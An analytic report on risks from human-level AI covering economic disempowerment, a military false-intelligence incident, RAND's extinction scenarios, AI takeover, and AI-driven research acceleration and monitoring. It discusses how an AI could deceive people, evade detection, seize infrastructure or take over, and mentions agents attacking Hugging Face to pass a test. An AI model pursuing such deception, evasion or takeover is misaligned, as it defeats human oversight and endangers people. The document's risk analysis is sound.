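Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI and to let it choose investments and suppliers, because waiting for human approval would slow them down. Tax rules could add to the pressure. If a worker costs $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll taxes, a company saves money by switching to AI that costs $55,000, even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make it hard for a company to return to human staff if it regrets the change.

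People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 10%. For every $60 they once received out of $100, workers would now receive $100 out of $1,000, making them two thirds richer despite their smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and call it absolute when people struggle to meet even basic needs. If the price of land had also risen tenfold, the workers could buy only a sixth as much land as before, and food might become expensive too.

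One reply is that people would still legally own the AI and so receive its profits. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would become poor, but ownership protects most people much less, because someone who lives on wages and owns no shares gains nothing from higher profits unless a government redistributes them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they think people would still lose their role in economic decisions. Even shareholders may lose control of an AI-run company if they can't follow what it is doing, though they would still have a claim on its profits.

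Sceptics can also point out that evidence of job losses from AI is still weak. The AI models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in 2026 didn't meet the standard it expects of an employee. This is one reason adoption might be slow, which would give governments time to respond. But current wages and employment may be a poor guide to what comes later. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. The model doesn't show that a collapse is coming, though, and a theory that fits both rising and falling wages needs other evidence.

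The model also assumes that AI eventually does every job. AI that works only through a computer would leave plumbing, nursing and construction to people. Wages for that work might even rise, although former office workers would compete for the same jobs. Electricians who could shut off a data centre's electricity would have considerable bargaining power. Human-level AI could therefore take a lot of economic power from office workers, but taking it from most people would probably require capable robots as well.

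### Culture and government

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, in which they include beliefs and customs as well as art. In the past, ideas that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful idea could survive without human followers.

Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting would then make even other companies' models behave like Sydney. But Sydney did little harm and people did most of the spreading, so it is weak evidence that culture could function without people.

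AI companions may be a more realistic concern, because one with unlimited patience could take up a large part of someone's life without being brilliant. Kulveit and colleagues compare one possible outcome to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever and share it more widely, but have little influence in the modern states around them.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. It can use the money to keep the army and a small elite loyal, and other citizens have less influence over it. Norway stayed democratic after it found large amounts of oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still needs people to run its courts, schools and army.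 A government that relied on AI for these jobs as well would depend on its citizens much less than any oil state does.

AI could also make it harder for people to protest. It could read messages for signs of a planned demonstration, which takes patience more than exceptional intelligence. A government that wanted one watcher for every 100 residents in a country of 50 million would need 500,000 watchers, and few governments could recruit and trust that many people. If Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each AI copy needs is right, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could have run more than a million copies.

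Voters could stop a lot of this by electing governments that tax AI companies or require human judges and police officers, while most voters still have jobs and influence. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might survive but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to recommend and write laws and to explain existing ones. Ministers have always relied on advisers, though. With human-level AI, the problem is more likely to be that it writes far more laws than a parliament can read, since lawyers could probably still understand each one.

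### Could one system correct another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence parts of society have on each other can work against people as easily as it can protect them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so trouble in one part of society might meet resistance from another. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change both government policy and public attitudes.

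They also think a solution in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages. But they then depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. The government can then more easily ignore an election result it dislikes.

Things need not get worse, because the same kinds of influence can also help people. Health campaigners, for example, eventually persuaded governments to restrict tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends heavily on the claim that companies, governments and individuals will all have growing reasons to choose AI over people. A company automates to keep up with its rivals and a country to keep up with its neighbours, and neither can safely stop alone.

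Laws can control this kind of competition within a country. Child labour laws, for instance, stop companies from undercutting one another by employing children. AI advisers that served ordinary people well might also help them notice the danger and organise against it. Competition between countries is harder to control because there is no world government to pass such a law, so the argument seems stronger for armies than for companies.

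Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Tracking this could reveal a loss of control that would not appear in job statistics, because a company can keep all its staff and still let AI decide what they do.

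### A market of limited agents

People might lose influence to AI before any single system reached human level. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) suggest that general intelligence may first emerge from a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Like people in companies and financial markets, the agents could work together or trade with one another to do things that none could do alone. For example, one agent might design a product, another find suppliers and a third negotiate the contracts.

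A developer who tested each agent separately might find nothing alarming, and there might be nobody in charge of them all. Groups of agents often failed to reach agreement in laboratory games, but agents in a market wouldn't need to be good at this, because each one only has to decide whether to buy or sell at the current price. Tomašev and colleagues are describing a possibility, however, and such a network might stop working whenever a job needed an ability that none of the agents had. People who could supply that ability would keep some of their influence.

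### Trusting a system that gets it wrong

AI can also influence important decisions because people trust it more than they should. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN reported in September on a claim that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The claim was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

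Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it like any other report.

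Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship doesn't always lead to fighting. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

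The chatbot caused trouble because it wasn't competent enough, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a goal of its own. A more capable system might have identified the cargo correctly. Nobody had put the chatbot in charge of anything, but its answer had influence because the analyst included it in a kind of document that officers were used to acting on. People caught the error only shortly before the planned boarding.

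Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. In research from Wharton, an American business school, people also relied on a chatbot's judgement even when they knew it was wrong (Defense One, 2026).

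More than 1.3 million American military personnel used the military's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. This doesn't mean that AI replaced any of them, but the ship incident shows that AI can affect a military decision while people still hold all the jobs.

Faster work also leaves less time for checking. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that the US military's Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. If analysts had a combined 100 hours a day to check these targets, the time per target would fall from six minutes to 72 seconds. If 1% of the targets were mistakes, the number of mistakes to catch each day would rise from 10 to 50.

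People also make deadly mistakes. When an American missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026, critics suspected AI, but sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* later reported that the strike had killed an estimated 120 children, and that investigators had found two main failures. Staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note, and military computer systems hadn't exchanged information. AI that connected those systems might have alerted someone to the note. It could make such disasters rarer if it made fewer mistakes than people and people kept checking its work, but it would be harder to keep them checking the more often it was right.

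## Could human-level AI cause human extinction?

A war started by a false report could kill millions of people, but others would almost certainly survive. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how his team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Its hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear war,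 engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

The objection that an AI might think of a fourth method is weaker for human-level AI than for superintelligence. The RAND team had human-level minds too, and a population of similar minds would probably have many of the same ideas, although a million of them could search for much longer.

### Reaching the last survivors

The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. RAND concludes that even if AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail). There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

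In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But he cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. Even on the worse estimate, as many as 3 billion people would survive.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill all but about one person in 2 million to leave fewer than 4,000. The 800,000 might still struggle, because a town of 10,000 would have a single survivor, who would have to find other people and a way to grow food. Whole communities that the disease never reached would have better prospects.

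RAND judges that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. But communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and to cause extinction, the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's conclusion that it could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

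According to RAND, ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, even to the poles. Enormous quantities of far more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. This scenario came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis, but it wasn't clear what AI would contribute. Anyone who tried it would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

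The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident, and that even a deliberate attempt would be immensely difficult.

### What an attempt would need

RAND lists four things that an AI would need, and expects an attempt to fail if any of them is missing:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection for long enough
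- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. None of them calls for superhuman ability by definition, so a large population of human-level systems might in principle meet them.

The objective is the easiest to imagine, because a person could supply it. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to kill everyone except its own members and carried out attacks with nerve agents. Such groups are rare, but one that controlled many copies of an obedient model wouldn't have to convert each copy to its beliefs. Misaligned systems seem less likely to pursue extinction for its own sake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were trying to pass a test.

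Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI would need the objective of causing human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he suggests that AI systems that had already taken over might kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by heating the planet until the oceans boiled. He thinks this is a more likely cause of extinction than AI that aims to kill people. If he is right, RAND's first requirement is too strict for AI that already has complete power and an industry far larger than today's, but it still seems reasonable for human-level systems that have neither.

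Control of physical systems is harder. AI agents have already taken over simulated industrial networks, and a large population of agents could attack many real ones at once. But extinction would probably require control of a series of systems, while serious damage might require only one. If agents had an independent 50% chance of taking over each of ten facilities, they would have a 99.9% chance of taking over at least one, but only a 0.1% chance of taking over all ten.

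In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could exploit a flaw shared by many robots, and that a single software update might put millions of them under an adversary's control. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start and favouring specialised machines over general-purpose ones. These precautions would also limit what hostile human-level AI systems could do with any robots they captured.

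An AI may need only ordinary human ability to persuade people to help it. AI limited to human typing speed has already matched coached debaters, and helpers, such as equipment suppliers, needn't know what they are helping with. Keeping the plan secret would be harder, especially over years of preparation. Once large numbers of people began to die, the survivors would know that something was wrong, and the AI would have to kill them while they tried to stop it.

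### Keeping the power on

AI needs people to run power stations, repair transmission lines and replace broken parts. In RAND's disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" after enough people had died. The AI would therefore grow weaker as it killed more people, and it would still have to find survivors in remote places.

Like Richards and colleagues, AI Impacts argues that AI depends on people, so an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would also destroy itself. It estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Replacements come from a global supply chain that relies on knowledge engineers pass on through apprenticeship and experience. An AI might work out how to do all of this work itself, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice. People would also find it much easier to notice an AI making its own chips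 than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

This argument assumes that the AI wants to survive after humans are gone. RAND's requirement is less demanding, since an AI that didn't mind dying would only have to outlast the last people. It might run for some time on what they left behind. The world already has millions of AI chips, so a small group of systems that needed 10,000 would have plenty of spares, and solar panels could replace the grid. But the AI would still need capable robots, or people willing to help it to the end, to fetch the chips, connect the panels and reach survivors in remote valleys and on distant islands.

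An AI that wanted to survive would need much more. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, describes a "self-sufficient AI population", which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it might grow by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, manufacture silicon wafers and chips, and build power stations and data centres. Skill alone wouldn't be enough, because a system that knew how to repair a power station might have no robots to do it with if people had kept the maintenance work for themselves.

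The case for taking this possibility seriously is that human-level minds already run the whole industrial economy, even though no single person understands all of it. A large enough population of human-level AI systems could presumably run it too if it had enough robot bodies and learned the practical knowledge that people now hold. How soon that might happen depends heavily on robotics.

### How far do robots have to go?

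Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. The guess is rough because neither has mapped all the jobs involved.

As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots that aren't yet very useful. She suspects that their main weakness is the AI that controls them, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. He says robots can dance but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, a task for which the human hand relies on a great many touch sensors and very precise movements. He adds that a prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human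 body can work for decades.

Better software wouldn't immediately provide enough robots. If factories made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would take ten years to make just over 10 million and about 14 years to make 100 million. Those robots would also have to last. A fleet of 10 million that each worked for five years would need 2 million replacements a year. If each broke down after a week, the fleet would need 520 million replacements or major repairs a year, and much of its work would go into maintaining the fleet.

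Specialised machines could do a lot of the work instead. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. That would make AI much more productive without making it self-sufficient. If a mine in Chile needed one person to clear an occasional blockage, an AI population that relied on the mine's metal would still depend on that person.

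A lack of practical knowledge could cause further delay. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still around, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to be better at learning by trial and error.

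Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and thinks it may never happen. He points out that delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier, but they still haven't. Vermeer and colleagues think a robot that can do most physical tasks could plausibly arrive soon, but say many problems remain in making the underlying models practical.

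The faster forecasts tend to rely on AI well above human level. Cotra's forecast includes large increases in general intelligence, and she sees a second route in which superintelligent systems invent tiny self-replicating machines. Luisa Rodriguez summarises a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which superintelligences build a robot economy by directing today's robots or coaching unskilled workers by phone. Human-level systems could coach workers too, but they would presumably make more mistakes and solve new engineering problems more slowly.

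*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots building other robots might create the necessary infrastructure in about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That seems much too fast for a workforce of ordinary engineers who had to wait for machines and test results. According to the same analysis, the infrastructure would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, which would be difficult to hide.

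### Taking control first

One reply to RAND is that AI wouldn't have to begin by killing everyone. Conquerors usually win by destroying people's ability or will to resist. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, with a population of about 9 million, soon surrendered. An AI that gained lasting control of the world could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed, and could, for example, order people to build the robots that would replace them.

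RAND examined three ways to kill people, and doubted an AI would succeed largely because it would be hard to reach the last survivors while the AI's own support collapsed. An AI that already ruled and had unlimited time would face neither problem in the same form, so the study can't show that extinction after a takeover is unlikely.

But the reply also changes the question from whether AI could kill everyone to whether it could take control and keep it. RAND didn't study that, and the reply doesn't show that human-level systems could do it. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. AI systems without robots would need human soldiers and police to occupy a country, and those people could change sides.

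The extra time also lasts only as long as the AI rules. If people had a 1% chance of regaining control each year, the AI would have about a 37% chance of still ruling after a century and almost no chance after a thousand years. A world government run by AI might be more stable, since no foreign army could liberate its subjects. But human-level rulers would still make mistakes, and they would depend on their subjects until they had replaced them.

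Even if AI took permanent control, extinction wouldn't be certain. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, everyone would die in about 25% of cases. In the other 75%, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which makes the overall expected death toll about half of all people. He doesn't put extinction higher partly because keeping people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. John Clark Levin thinks that either relatively few deaths or extinction is more likely than an outcome in between, because people would fight back instead of passively letting an expanding industry kill them.

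Greenblatt also expects less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because winning without doing so would be harder. Human-level systems might therefore be less likely than a superintelligence to take over, but cause more deaths if they tried.

### Why smaller disasters are easier to cause

Forecasters have generally thought an AI catastrophe more likely than extinction. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* collects older forecasts, in which the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. For superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, the medians were 2% and 0.4%. These forecasts covered AI in general, so they don't apply directly to human-level systems. Their threshold for catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is also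 about 80 times Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths.

Real epidemics have passed that threshold and still left survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, and that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the Indigenous people of the Americas. Evidence that AI could help cause a terrible pandemic is therefore good evidence of catastrophic risk, but anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction also has to explain what would happen to people on islands, in remote settlements and in communities that close their borders.

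An AI system also wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to kill ten million people, because most power stations, chip factories and repair crews would survive. Permanent disempowerment wouldn't require self-sufficiency either, and could even be easier with people's help. Human electricians could keep working for as long as they were needed, whether under an AI that ruled through human officials or in an economy where people had gradually lost influence. Slow progress in robotics is therefore a much better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt either of these outcomes.

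Irreversible collapse is harder to assess. The AI wouldn't have to find and kill every isolated group, but it would have to do enough damage to prevent any recovery. A few thousand survivors might be enough to continue the species but lack the skills to run a steelworks. RAND adds that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow long after the AI had stopped working. In that case, the AI wouldn't need to survive without people, but its initial attack would still have to destroy far more than one that killed ten million.

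## How long would AI stay at human level, and does that change what to guard against?

Some researchers think human-level AI hardly deserves separate attention because AI won't stay at that level for long. If far more capable systems soon follow, human-level ones may have only a few months to cause harm first, and superintelligence remains the main danger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. In *The Problem* (2024), it argues that AI has no particular reason to stop improving at human level. Evolution couldn't easily enlarge the human brain, because a bigger brain would need a wider birth canal, which would make walking harder. But a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors can switch at least ten million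 times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, AI went from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest within a year.

Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and always learns who won. Few jobs give such clear feedback, so AI might overtake people at some jobs years before others. MIRI also expects AI's abilities to be uneven at first, but thinks strong systems will be well beyond the human range.

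### When AI does the research

The main reason to expect AI to stay at human level only briefly is a possible intelligence explosion, the feedback loop of AI improving AI that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

How quickly AI would surpass human level depends on how much each generation speeds up the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take just under two years. If each took 90% as long instead, ten generations would take about six and a half years.

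*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case in which capabilities would become infinite in a finite time. It concentrates on a weaker possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stop growing. AI could do all the research without causing self-sustaining acceleration, because each discovery might be harder to make than the last.

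In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how strongly extra research effort improves AI algorithms, e is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and c is how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1 and c is about 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. So e has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

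To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had provided almost no benefit, productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham's team thinks the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

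But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% in total and the next eight had provided the rest, the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just over the threshold. So the calculation is better evidence about the previous two years than about the next one.

The feedback could also be weaker if AI is good at running experiments but bad at choosing them, if experiments need more computing power than companies can provide, or if new data matters more than new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. In that case, AI could become superhuman in those fields while remaining mediocre at much else.

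### What is happening inside Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

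These percentages don't show how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reports that something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human code review had become the new bottleneck.

Anthropic has set a threshold for the overall pace of AI progress, which is met when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

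METR was less sure. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report on this risk didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

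METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the change, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Without AI, then, the pace might have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Employees had given much higher estimates of how much the latest model sped up their own work, up to 12 times. METR gave these estimates little weight because one person's work can speed up without the whole company speeding up.

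Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That's a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR warns that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

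Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She calculates from a "naive extrapolation" that AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck.

Cotra's calculation depends heavily on its "if". A company that makes two years of progress every year may have sped up once, when AI became good at writing code, and then stayed at the new pace. That would fit Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. On this evidence, a human-level stage of only a year or two and a much longer one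 are both serious possibilities.

### A short stage for some, a long one for others

Even if the leading companies soon moved beyond human-level AI, it could remain in use elsewhere for a long time. Criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded, and companies would probably keep running older ones because they were cheaper. The first superintelligence might help defend against these systems if it did what people wanted, but MIRI's central argument is that it probably wouldn't.

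Fast progress would also leave less time to prepare. Suppose developers need three months to test each new generation of AI properly. If a generation lasts 12 months, they have nine months to fix the problems they find, but if it lasts four months, they have only one month. Serious accidents with human-level AI might persuade people to be more careful with superintelligence, but only if there is time to investigate them and agree on what to do.

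### Would people be safe if progress stopped?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and, if it does, will destroy humanity. They describe four ways this argument could fail. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful (a technical plateau), or people could ban the necessary research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

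A technical plateau wouldn't require political agreement or success in controlling AI, which makes it sound the most comfortable of these. However, Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might still destroy humanity, a route they call "supernumerosity". By their definition, a plateau counts as a survival story only if AI stays too weak to destroy humanity through either misuse or misalignment, so progress might have to stop well below human level.

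AI capabilities could also stop improving while the number of copies kept growing. If the world's AI computing continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, it could support almost 400 times as many copies after five years. Robots might improve too, and companies could keep replacing staff. A plateau therefore wouldn't prevent mass misuse or a gradual loss of influence.

A plateau at human level would make some dangers easier to deal with, though. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could protect people for thousands of years, partly because AI would keep gaining abilities that existing safeguards weren't built to handle. That would happen much less often on a plateau. Defenders could spend years repairing the same kinds of weakness, and an attacker couldn't just wait for a better model. It would also remain very difficult for AI to cause human extinction if it still depended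 on people to run mines and power stations.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate that if each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. By the same rough calculation, if a plateau at human level gave no protection, three would remain and the chance would double to 12.5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the arguments from numbers and misuse are much stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count it as survival if AI rules the world and leaves people free in their private lives, so anyone who regards that as permanent disempowerment has less reason to find a plateau comforting.

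### An agreement against superintelligence

People who think human level is a brief stage want to prevent the next one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing anyone could use to train a model:

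| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, since Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computing. A limit on computing wouldn't be enough by itself, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one using about 240 times the computing with today's algorithms, or roughly half of what Grok 4 used. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

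To check members' compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research, but people could keep using current AI. They think humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI might make more likely, so they give priority to preventing a disaster that nobody could reverse. They note that the halt would also help with misuse and unemployment. But it would mainly keep those problems from growing. If today's models can already help a gang hack into hospitals, the gang could keep using them.

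The chip rules could do more about human-level AI than the training limits could. By Karnofsky's estimate of what each copy needs, 16 H100s could run about 40 copies, enough for a gang but far fewer than the huge populations he worries about. Inspectors checking what larger sites run might also notice a group of rogue agents.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty could give authoritarian governments new opportunities. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

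### Safeguards for abilities that AI already has

Measures against present dangers tend to be more ordinary. Developers can limit who uses a model, protect it from theft, monitor its agents and report incidents. Such measures also include the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and none of them requires agreement about superintelligence.

According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action first and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases. So although people supervise these agents, other AI systems largely determine which of their actions people see.

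Many developers use thresholds to decide which models need their strictest precautions. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The line between them falls near the limit of human expertise. Specialists have already made the known weapons, so an AI only as good as those specialists might help someone else make them, while a novel weapon would need a discovery nobody has made.

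A system could therefore cross CB-1 without being superhuman at anything, and a developer that waited for superintelligence would act much too late. It is less clear whether crossing the second threshold requires superhuman ability, because human scientists invented all the existing weapons. A large enough group of human-level AIs might invent another if they had laboratories and time.

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research is different because it serves as an early warning. Fast progress isn't harmful in itself, but it may bring more capable systems before anyone is ready. Rodriguez reports that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. These steps would also help against the dangers of human-level AI. For example, a thief could run many copies of a stolen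 model without safeguards, whether or not the model could improve itself.

### Pauses and warnings

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused some of its work that year. These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop for a while when something goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that they would stop for years because of something that hadn't yet happened.

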